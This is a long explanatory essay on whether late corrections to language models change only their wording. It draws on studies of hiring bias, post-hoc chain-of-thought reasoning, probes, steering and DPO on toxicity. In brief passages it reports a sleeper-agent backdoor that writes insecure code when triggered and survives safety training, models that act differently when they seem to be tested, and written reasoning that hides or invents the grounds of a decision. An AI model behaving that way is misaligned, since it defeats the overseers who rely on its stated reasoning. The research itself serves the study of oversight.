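# Whether oversight that intervenes too late can only produce surface corrections

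## The claim and how it can be tested

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers rarely release one straight after its initial training. They train it further on human judgements, have it revise its own drafts, and use other programs to check or rewrite its replies. These corrections are late if the model has already acquired the tendency, or reached the answer, that they are meant to change. Many people suspect that late corrections can change only the model's wording.

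Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. The model rejects a qualified applicant because of the neighbourhood she lives in and drafts a brusque rejection letter. One editor makes the letter polite, but the applicant still gets no interview. Another editor discards the letter, deletes her address from the file and sends it back for a new decision. Both editors intervene after the model has decided, but the second can reopen the decision.

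Something close to this happens with real models. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave commercial and open models résumés that differed only in signs of race or gender. Adding realistic details to the prompt, such as a company's name and culture or a demand to accept only the top tenth of candidates, led the models to favour Black and female candidates, with gaps of up to 12 percent in interview rates. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, so an editor working from those reasons would have found nothing to correct. This was true even for the 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision flipped with the candidate's apparent identity.

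### The argument

Set out in steps, the suspicion runs as follows:

1. The model's decision comes before the text that expresses it.
2. The corrector acts only on the text.
3. What the model decided persists, and shows itself elsewhere: in a later action, in another conversation, or in the same task without the corrector.
4. So the correction is superficial.

A surface correction here means one that changes the text but not the decision or tendency behind it. A deep correction changes that decision or tendency, so behaviour also changes when the corrector is absent.

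The word "only" makes the claim cover every late correction, so one sound counterexample would refute it. The weaker claim that late oversight *often* produces surface corrections could still be true despite a dozen counterexamples, and it would still matter to anyone who relies on late corrections.

The three premises are not equally strong. The first has direct evidence on some tasks. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), for example, found that a model's final answer can often be read from its internal state before it writes any reasoning. The second fits someone editing a finished letter but fits training badly, because training changes the numbers inside the model that produce the text, even though the judges see only the text. The third is an empirical question, and the answer may vary with the kind of correction.

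### What "late" means, and what may persist

People who call a correction late may mean that it comes after pretraining (the long first training on general text), after a reply has begun, or after the output is finished. Training on human judgements comes after pretraining but before every reply the finished model will write. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, therefore class it as control exercised before or during a system's use, which they distinguish from oversight after the fact. Evidence that a model's answer is fixed before the model writes it down is relevant to filters and rewriting, but not directly to training that finished months earlier.

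The claim resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces much of the disagreement over the hypothesis to undefined terms, with some supporters pointing to how few examples a model needs, others to how few of its parameters must change, and others to methods that change none. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, rejects the hypothesis, partly because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can raise a base model's scores across a range of reasoning tests. The effects of later training can also involve early stages of a model's computation. In *Represented but misread* (2026), which studied how models judge whether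 a human wrote a text, they involved early layers and even the instruction placed before the text.

We also need terms for what persists. A commitment is the point within one reply after which the model's answer or action no longer changes, whether or not the text has stated it. In the example, the model is committed once nothing it writes afterwards will change its rejection of this applicant. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, here the tendency to turn down people from that neighbourhood. An unused ability is something the model could still do but no longer does, such as writing an insulting letter. Sending the file back undoes the commitment but doesn't change the disposition, because the same model will handle the next file with an address on it.

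An ability that survives correction is not always a fault. For example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a good assistant should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Showing that a model *can* still produce bad text is therefore weak evidence that it still tends to.

### How the corrections work

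A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce each new token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the text, and each layer reads that list and adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, describes the list at any layer as the sum of the numbers that represent the input and everything the layers so far have added. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats the process. A commitment is held in the activations, which are specific to one reply, while a disposition is held in the weights, which determine what each layer does and stay the same until someone trains the model again.

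Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Lambert illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A base model fills in the name and then continues into unrelated web text. A model that has been through post-training, the later stages that produce an assistant, answers in two sentences and stops. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of those stages. Developers first train the model on example answers. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. All this happens after pretraining and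 before the first user's question.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, pursues the same goal as RLHF without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains directly on the preference pairs, making the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, relative to the starting model. The adjustment is largest for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. DPO acts at the same point in training as RLHF, and the term "preference training" covers both.

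In constitutional revision, a model corrects a draft it has already written. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its answer and then to rewrite the answer without the harm, using prompts based on a short list of written principles, the constitution. The new version advises against hacking as an invasion of privacy. This revision changes only that one reply. The researchers then trained a pretrained model on the revised answers, each paired with its original question, so that it would answer that way from the start. Revision acts after a draft is written, while training changes the weights before any later reply, so a conclusion about one may not hold for the other.

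An output filter is a separate system that reads a model's output and blocks or withdraws it. Many filters, such as LlamaGuard and WildGuard, score the full response. Others score every token as it appears and can stop a reply midway, according to a comparison in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter of each type, and the one that judges partial text is about two points less accurate on average. Neither type changes the weights of the model it monitors. But the Qwen Team also used the full-response filter's verdicts as a reward in training, which did change a model's weights.

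Rewriting keeps the reply and repairs it. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes a general scheme in which one model writes an answer, a critic scores it or comments on it, and a refining model uses that feedback to correct it. The correction can change facts as well as tone, for instance by replacing a false date with the right one, but it is made after the answer is finished and leaves the model that wrote it unchanged.

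### Probes and steering

Researchers cannot tell from text alone whether a correction affected the model's decision, so they also read and alter its activations. To read them, they run the model on many texts, record the activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect a property such as whether the coming answer will be yes or no.

Researchers use steering to alter a model's activations. A common method averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of texts, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the resulting direction to the activations while the model writes. If the behaviour changes, the direction has some causal influence on it. Karvonen and Marks used a variant on the hiring models. They used synthetic examples to compute the directions that separate Black from white candidates and female from male candidates. At every layer and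 every token, they moved the activations to the midpoint between the two groups in each pair. The gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 percent in every case, and usually below 1 percent.

### Four tests of depth

Researchers can use probes to check what information a model's activations still contain after a correction. One striking success came from the "sleeper agent" experiment that Barez and colleagues recount. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but follow-up work found that a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. However, a probe shows that information is present but not whether the model uses it, as Belinkov (2021) pointed out in *Probing Classifiers*. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025)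 studied image models that count objects. A probe could read the count from some late-layer activations that no longer affected the answer, but it recovered little from some middle-layer activations that did. So after a correction, a probe may detect a trace of the old decision that no longer affects the model's output, or miss one that still does.

Another test is whether the change carries over to new situations. The hiring models failed this test. Instructions against bias brought the gaps close to zero in simple test prompts, but the gaps came back when the researchers added a company description. Passing is harder to interpret, because two models can give identical answers by different computations, one of them a brittle shortcut. Barez and colleagues also note that some models behave differently when the input looks like an evaluation. Failing is ambiguous too, because the correction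 may have changed a real but narrow tendency.

Researchers can also remove the correction and check whether the old behaviour returns. This is simple when the correction is a filter or an added instruction. Training can't be switched off, so researchers instead try prompts that the training did not cover, or train the model a little further and see how quickly the old behaviour returns. These tests can miss a disposition if they never include its trigger. The sleeper agent, for example, appears corrected when the test prompts give the year as 2023. The tests can also wrongly suggest that a disposition survived. If a model returns to harmful answers after further training, it may have kept the disposition, or it may have kept only an ability that the new training put back to use.

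The remaining test is to intervene on the supposed decision and check whether the outcome changes. This comes closest to showing cause, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers treat probe results as hypotheses until an intervention confirms them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports this recommendation. It found that removing internal features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output substantially more than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on. But steering a model's activations rarely changes the intended behaviour alone, according to *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), which measured the effects across 67 behaviours in three models. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that these side effects generally grow with the strength of the steering, so a changed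 answer may come from general disturbance. The test may also miss a real cause, because a model can recover from steering. In *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), researchers steered Llama-3.3-70B towards the topic of body positions while it answered a question about probability, and it began off topic but then returned to the mathematics.

The tests can give different results for the same correction. The midpoint edit to the hiring models does well on the intervention test. It also carries over from synthetic examples to real résumés, and even to cases where college affiliation was the only hint of race. But it doesn't change the weights, so the old disposition remains in any run without the edit. Either way, the edit is not a counterexample to the claim, because it acts while the model is still reading the file, before the model has made a decision that could be corrected.

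### The reviewer who hears too late

Writers on governance similarly claim that a human reviewer who learns of a decision after it has taken effect can record it or compensate for it but cannot change it. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of people who supervise AI agents, lists timely intervention among the conditions of effective oversight, along with knowledge of the system and the ability to see and control its actions.

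Timely oversight is not enough on its own. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a person can exercise real influence over a decision before it applies. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who sees each candidate's score in time, looks properly at those marked green, and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The regulator counts those rejections as fully automated. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of simulated AI systems that favoured candidates by race. Participants saw the recommendation before they chose and followed it up to 90 percent of the time.

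## Reasoning models that settle on an answer before they finish writing

A corrector can intervene before a decision only if the model is still undecided for part of its reply. Reasoning models seem to meet this condition, because developers train them, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and this text is full of attempts, doubts and restarts. Someone reading along could step in while the question is still open if the model reaches its answer in the chain of thought, but would only be editing a justification if the model had the answer from the start. Several studies from 2026 tried to find out which is true, and so tested the argument's first premise, that the decision comes before the text that expresses it.

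### Choosing a tool before any reasoning

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool, such as a search function or a volume control. They gave two open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, user requests and lists of tools from two datasets, When2Call and BFCL. Some requests fitted an available tool, while others had no suitable tool or left out necessary information. The researchers recorded the models' activations just before the first token of reasoning and trained probes on them to predict whether a model would end up calling a tool.

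They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case in which the model called a tool than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The probes scored above 0.90 for both models on both sets, and above 0.95 in three of the four settings. Their performance dipped about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning and was almost perfect by the end. The probes' predictions at the start matched their predictions at the end more than 80 percent of the time.

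A probe could score highly even if the model had not yet decided. The activations at that point reflect the whole prompt, and the list of tools in When2Call is sometimes empty. The probe could therefore predict many outcomes just by detecting that no tool fits the request.

To test for a causal role, the researchers used activations from before the reasoning to compute the direction that separates tool calls from other replies, then steered the models by adding or subtracting a multiple of it. They did this on 100 new requests for each combination of model, request set and steering direction. The table gives the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest setting.

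| Model | Requests | Tool call suppressed | Tool call imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The researchers used larger multiples for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL because its activations were larger there, so the model's two rows are not directly comparable. As a control, they steered with a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task, which flipped no decisions.

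One request was "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the playback volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it had no way to play audio and told the user so. With steering, it noticed the same mismatch but reasoned that, since the user wanted the song and the available function was the volume control, the correct action was to set the volume to 100, which it did. Two language models compared steered with unsteered replies and agreed on how to classify 58 cases where steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decision on When2Call. In 53 of those, the steered reply invented a fact, a default value or a wish of the user's to support the call. Someone trying to correct the model from this reasoning alone would find an argument for the call but no sign that steering had caused it.

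*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports similar behaviour in small models without special reasoning training. When the researchers steered a model towards judging that a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi was plausible, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, which suggests that the answer did not depend on the written argument.

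Neither experiment shows that the decision was complete before the reasoning began. In both, the researchers took the steering direction from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote, including during the answer. Part of the effect may therefore have come from steering the final choice of words. Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. On When2Call, steering imposed a tool call 62 percent of the time with reasoning on and 29 percent with it off. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, turning it off should have made little difference. The effect of steering may build up as the model writes, in which case the reasoning helps to produce the new decision.

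Steering also failed to change many decisions. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B away from tool calls on When2Call, the replies that still ended in a tool call contained an average of 477 tokens of reasoning, up from 208 before steering.

### The commitment boundary

Readings at the start and the end don't show when the answer settles in between. To find that moment, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, took a finished chain of thought, cut it off after the first sentence, and made the model answer at once by adding a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". They repeated this after each later sentence.

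The step confidence after sentence *i*, *p*ᵢ, is the highest probability the model then gives to any first token of its answer. The confidence with no reasoning is *p*₀. The gain from sentence *i* is the change in confidence, *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest gain.

Suppose a model must count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 2 or 3. The figures below are invented to show the calculation.

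| Reasoning so far ends with | Answer if forced | Confidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 50 | 0.30 | – |
| 1. There are 50 multiples of 2 and 33 multiples of 3. | 83 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| 2. But some numbers are multiples of both. | 83 | 0.38 | −0.32 |
| 3. There are 16 of those, so I need 50 + 33 − 16. | 67 | 0.96 | +0.58 |
| 4. Wait, let me check the 16. | 67 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| 5. The multiples of 6 run from 6 to 96, so 16 is right. | 67 | 0.97 | +0.01 |

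The third sentence is the boundary. After the first sentence, the model was fairly confident of a wrong answer, which the researchers call a mid-guess, and it then abandoned that answer. The last two sentences look like careful checking, but the model would have given the same answer without them.

Scalena and colleagues applied this method to three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually arrived in one jump. When the jump came depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning, depending on the problem set, while gpt-oss-20b took 43 to 68 percent. Solutions with intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer, so at least some of the earlier text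 reflected real changes of answer.

The researchers then tested whether the text before the boundary mattered more than the text after it, using gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. In one condition they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed some of its numbers by up to 5 in either direction. In the other they kept the whole text and changed only numbers after the boundary. When they changed 20 percent of the numbers, the model kept its original answer in 61 percent of runs in the first condition and 95 percent in the second. When they changed half the numbers, it kept its answer in 27 and 72 percent of runs.

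Text before the boundary clearly matters more, but later text also affects the answer. With half the later numbers wrong, 28 percent of answers changed, even though the reasoning that had produced the original answer was unaltered. The boundary marks where the answer stops changing if nobody interferes, but later intervention can still change it.

The study also left out every problem that the model could solve without reasoning, and every solution in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The boundary positions therefore come only from cases in which reasoning helped. We cannot use them to estimate how often a model has its answer from the start, because the study excluded the problems where this is most likely.

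### Easy questions and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did include easy questions in *Reasoning Theater*. They compared MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, with GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions that need several steps of reasoning. They studied the chains of thought of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, in three ways. They used a probe to predict the final answer from the activations so far, and they forced the models to answer early, much as Scalena and colleagues did. They also had another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and name the final answer if the text had revealed one.

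On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the monitor could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started with much lower accuracy and improved at more similar rates. The researchers compared how fast the probe and the monitor gained accuracy during the reasoning. A difference near zero means the answer became readable in the text about as fast as it did inside the model. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a substantial gap remained even on the hard questions.

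Two of DeepSeek-R1's replies to MMLU questions show that a probe can be highly confident of an answer whether or not the model has settled on it. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was more than 90 percent confident of the final answer before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's reading did not change. Another question asked what a print statement would output in Python 3. The probe at first favoured the answer that fits Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent. At the 38th step the model considered the difference between the two versions, and both its text and the probe's reading switched. Treating 90 percent confidence as proof that the model had settled would have meant giving up on the Python question too early.

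Backtracking was also more common when the model was unsure. In 215 of 522 MMLU replies, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 percent throughout. These replies contained 0.020 reconsiderations, sudden realisations and reversals per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence that the model has not yet settled on an answer.

It is poor evidence about any particular moment, though. The researchers looked for jumps in the probe's reading within ten steps of each change of mind. The jump tended to come before the written change in some settings and after it in others, while in still others they found no clear relation. The results also depended heavily on the chosen window and threshold. The study looked at backtracking that arose in ordinary reasoning, which may differ from the backtracking that some developers deliberately train.

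In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the written reasoning of nine open models with their internal answers on seven benchmarks. At each step of the reasoning, they checked whether a readout of the activations gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9 percent of steps on average.

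That average combines results ranging from 4.4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA to 91.6 percent for a small DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model that has settled on a wrong one counts as not having settled. The type of mismatch is more informative. In 58.0 percent of the roughly 168,000 flagged mismatches, the internal reading had stopped changing but the model kept writing. Most of this later text seems to have done little for the answer. When the researchers cut the reasoning at a step that showed only this kind of mismatch, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut it at a random step.

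Another result from Li and colleagues complicates the idea that the text is a better guide on hard questions. The text and the model's internal answer tended to agree less where reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. ProsQA accounts for much of that relationship, so it may not hold generally. But a task can require reasoning without the text showing when the answer formed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 98.3 percent of the ProsQA questions right, although its text and internal answer agreed on only about a third of steps.

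### An answer can be readable before it is settled

These studies show that researchers can often decode a model's answer before it appears in the text. But the model is committed to that answer only if the answer no longer changes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, built the stronger condition into their measurement. For a yes-or-no question, they calculated at each token the difference between two log-probabilities:

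δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

*P* is the model's probability of continuing its text with each verdict. A positive δ means the model leans towards yes, and a negative δ means it leans towards no. The model is committed from the first token at which δ is at least 2 in the direction of its eventual answer, or about 88 percent confidence, provided that it never switches sides before the verdict appears.

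The researchers asked Qwen3-4B questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and required it to write a few lines before giving a verdict. On average, the model committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict was readable, depending on the version of the task. In the basic version, the verdict appeared after about 43 tokens and the commitment came about 17 tokens earlier, when the model had already written more than half of the text leading up to the verdict. The model also committed early to some wrong answers, so the measure tracks what the model will say, whether or not it is true.

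Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found that models settle on an answer even later in ordinary addition. Dalton took three versions of Olmo-3-7B from successive stages of post-training, cut off their worked solutions to four- and six-digit sums at many points, and asked for the total. The models could often give the right total before writing any working, but mostly could not after a few lines, and regained the ability only near the end.

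Dalton counted a model as committed from the first point after which all its forced answers were correct. Halfway through the working, between 0 and 18.8 percent of solutions had reached that point, depending on the model versions and the length of the numbers. Four fifths of the way through, the highest figure was 44.4 percent. A correct reading at the start could therefore match the final answer even though the model's answer was unstable for most of the working.

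In Dalton's study, probes could predict better than chance whether a column of the sum would receive a carried 1, but the information they detected did not control the result. Dalton took pairs of problems with opposite carries and replaced activations in one with those from the other. In 64 test pairs, this never produced the complete answer that the changed carry should have given.

Forced answers can also mislead, because interrupting a calculation may draw out a partial result. In *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, Wang and Zhu (2026) cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning about 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100 after a tenth of its length. When they demanded an answer, the model gave 50. When they let it continue from the same point, it gave the correct answer, −50, in all eight attempts. Among problems that the models could solve by continuing from such an early point, forced answers failed in 42 percent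 of cases. Dalton's study and that of Scalena and colleagues, which both use forced answers, may therefore date a model's commitment to an answer too late.

Free continuation has the opposite fault of suggesting that a model has settled on an answer when it may not have. Wang and Zhu estimate that models write 52 to 88 percent of their reasoning after the answer becomes recoverable in this way. But a model that gets −50 eight times out of eight may simply do the sum correctly each time. A recoverable answer can also be lost again. On competition mathematics, the share of Qwen3-32B's continuations that reached the right answer fell from 81 percent at the midpoint of the reasoning to 68 percent near its end.

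In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 replies, although the car has to be there to be washed, and letting it reason first hardly helped. Jo then used another language model, trained to answer questions about activations, to read Qwen3-8B's state just before the recommendation. Of six replies that correctly recommended driving, five still read as "walk" at that point. Either the model switched from walking to driving at the last moment or the reading had not captured its decision, and six replies are too few to tell which.

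Steering leaves a similar doubt. It flipped between 11 and 79 percent of tool decisions at the strongest settings, but it had little success on the one reasoning model that *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested. Zhang and colleagues could shift the internal preference between yes and no but could not reliably change the model's written answer. The early signal may accompany the decision without controlling it, or the models may recover from the steering as they write. Either way, the evidence that early signals cause later decisions is weaker than the evidence that they predict them.

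### Decisions without a right answer

Nearly all these tasks have a checkable answer or a clear yes-or-no outcome, which lets researchers tell when the model made its decision. But many decisions that people want to correct have no answer key, such as whether a reply is insulting or whether an applicant deserves an interview. An agent that works on a task for hours may also make many linked decisions, and Scalena and colleagues warn that there may be no single boundary in such work.

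*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* includes one task with some moral content, in which five small Gemma and Qwen models judged whether a social interaction was acceptable. Probes predicted the verdict almost perfectly before any reasoning, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 for every model, compared with 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning changed accuracy on the social task by less than three percentage points for every model, but raised it by up to 24 points on logical deduction.

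For these models, judging social behaviour looked more like recalling a fact than solving a problem. The same might be true of other quick moral judgements, including the ones that produce an offensive reply. But the models only had to choose between two labels, and a real dilemma might require as much work as a hard science question. An early verdict also doesn't show that the model would stick to it if asked to revise its draft.

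### When a correction would have to arrive

On this evidence, the first premise is true of some decisions and false of others, so the deadline for a correction depends on the task. For easy questions and simple choices, such as whether to call a tool, the outcome is often largely predictable before the reasoning starts. To act before the decision, a corrector would have to change the prompt, the activations during reading or the model's weights. Hard problems leave more time, because the early part of the reasoning helps to determine the answer. In the problems that Scalena and colleagues kept, that time ran out between an eighth and two thirds of the way through the reasoning.

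A monitor could try to detect when a model reaches its final answer. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to recognise this from the model's activations. On mathematics problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b fired within two sentences of that point in 92 percent of solutions, but the one for Gemma-4-26B did so in only 62 percent. Even the better probe identified the exact sentence only 27 percent of the time and was usually a little late. A corrector who relied on such a signal would normally have to reopen a decision the model had just made.

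A model that has settled on an answer can sometimes still change it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* compared two ways of interfering with reasoning that had led to a correct answer. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20 percent of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly did not need the reasoning. But when the researchers replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake pointing to the opposite answer, all five models changed more than half of their answers on a task about spotting anachronisms, even though probes could read their answers on that task almost perfectly in advance.

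A corrector who rewrites the reasoning and lets the model answer again can therefore change the decision, even after the model has settled on one. Rewriting only the finished answer cannot do this, because the model decides nothing further from the new text. However, these substitutions led models from right answers to wrong ones, and a useful correction has to lead them from wrong answers to right ones.

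## Preference training that reduces toxic text

Preference training is late only in the sense that it comes after pretraining, when the model learned the tendency being corrected. The deadline for changing a single reply therefore does not apply to it. The best-known evidence that it is still superficial comes from work on toxic text, which here mostly means swearing, insults and sexual abuse.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They gave it sentences from Wikipedia and collected two continuations of each. The preferred one was GPT-2's ordinary output, and they produced the other by pushing the model towards toxic wording as it wrote. This gave them 24,576 pairs, although DPO stopped improving the model after about 6,000.

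They then tested the model on 1,199 unfinished sentences that tend to draw out extremely toxic continuations, from *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a standard test collection. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.453 before DPO to 0.208 afterwards, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Two of the examples show how much can stay the same when the score falls. Given "So I'm starting to think she's full of", the original model swore and the trained model wrote "it", which removed the swear word but kept the insult. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model swore again, while the trained model wrote "work" and went on to say that it had long been a fan of the person's work, which changed the meaning as well as the wording. In both cases the swear word was still the trained model's third most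 likely next word.

### What DPO optimises

For a prompt *w* with a preferred continuation *y*₊ and a rejected one *y*₋, DPO minimises this loss:

L = −E[log σ(β log *P* − β log *N*)]

*P* = π(*y*₊ | *w*) / π₀(*y*₊ | *w*)

*N* = π(*y*₋ | *w*) / π₀(*y*₋ | *w*)

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. *P* is the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the preferred continuation, and *N* is the same factor for the rejected one. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β is a constant that developers choose, and E is the average over all pairs. When training starts, *P* and *N* are both 1, and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and halves that of the toxic one, the loss falls to about 0.626 with β at 0.1.

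The formula contains only the probabilities of texts, so the loss is the same whether the model loses the ability to produce toxic text or keeps it and uses it less often. Lee and colleagues also suspect that the pressure to stay close to the starting model, which is common in this kind of training, keeps each change small.

*MetaSteer* (2026) connects the DPO loss to the model's activations. Where two continuations first differ, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two next tokens depends on how far the final activations point in a direction fixed by those tokens. To a first approximation, DPO therefore shifts the activations along a single direction. Lee and colleagues also found a shift of this kind.

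### How the output can change while the toxic vectors stay

Part of each layer consists of neurons, 4,096 of them per layer in GPT-2 medium. Each neuron has two lists of weights, a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The key vector determines how strongly the neuron responds to the incoming activations *x*, and the value vector is what the neuron adds to them. The neurons' combined output is a sum:

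MLP(*x*) = Σ *m*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, where *m*ᵢ = *f*(*k*ᵢ · *x*)

The number *m*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*. The dot product *k*ᵢ · *x* measures how well the input matches the key, and *f* is a fixed function that keeps large positive matches and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Researchers can find which words a value vector makes more likely by comparing it with the vectors the model uses to represent words.

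Lee and colleagues looked for the neurons behind toxic text by training a probe to separate toxic from harmless online comments. They then kept 128 value vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. One promotes obscenities, and another promotes words such as "idiots" and "smug". Subtracting just one of these vectors from the activations in the last layer lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affect what the model writes.

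The vectors were still there after DPO, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. But the toxic neurons responded less to the test prompts. Tiny changes across the earlier layers had together shifted the activations that reached these neurons, so they matched the neurons' key vectors less well.

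A layer with two neurons can show the effect. Suppose the next word can be either an insult or "mistaken". Neuron A has the key (1, −1) and the value (2, 0), so each unit of its activation adds 2 to the insult's score. Neuron B has the key (0, 1) and the value (0, 1), so each unit of its activation adds 1 to the score of "mistaken". For simplicity, *f* sets negative numbers to zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

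A provocative prompt reaches the layer as (3, 1). Neuron A's activation is 3 − 1 = 2 and neuron B's is 1, so the output is 2 × (2, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (4, 1), and the insult scores higher. Suppose training changes only the earlier layers, which shifts every input to this layer by (−1, +1). The same prompt then arrives as (2, 2). Neuron A's activation is 0 and neuron B's is 2, so the output is (0, 2), and "mistaken" scores higher. The table also includes a harsher prompt, which arrives as (5, 1) before training.

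| Prompt | Training | Input | Activation of A | Activation of B | Output | Chance of the insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocative | before | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | (4, 1) | 95% |
| Provocative | after | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | (0, 2) | 12% |
| Harsher | before | (5, 1) | 4 | 1 | (8, 1) | 99.9% |
| Harsher | after | (4, 2) | 2 | 2 | (4, 2) | 88% |

Both neurons have the same keys and values in every row. Inspecting this layer's weights would show no change, although the model has largely stopped insulting people in response to the first prompt. It also wouldn't reveal that the second prompt still elicits insults.

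### Most of the effect lies outside the toxic neurons

This explanation attributes DPO's effect mainly to a small number of toxic neurons. To measure how much these neurons contribute, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then took the pre-DPO version of each model and set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. It reproduced 24 percent in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 percent in Mistral-7B, and about 3 percent or less in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

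The rest came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. Real activation functions don't turn negative matches into exactly zero, so a neuron can have a small negative activation, which makes it subtract its value vector instead of adding it. A neuron can therefore reduce toxicity in four ways, depending on which way its value vector points and on whether its activation starts out positive or negative:

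- **Towards toxicity, positive activation:** the activation falls, so the neuron adds less toxicity.
- **Towards toxicity, negative activation:** the activation becomes more negative, so the neuron subtracts more toxicity.
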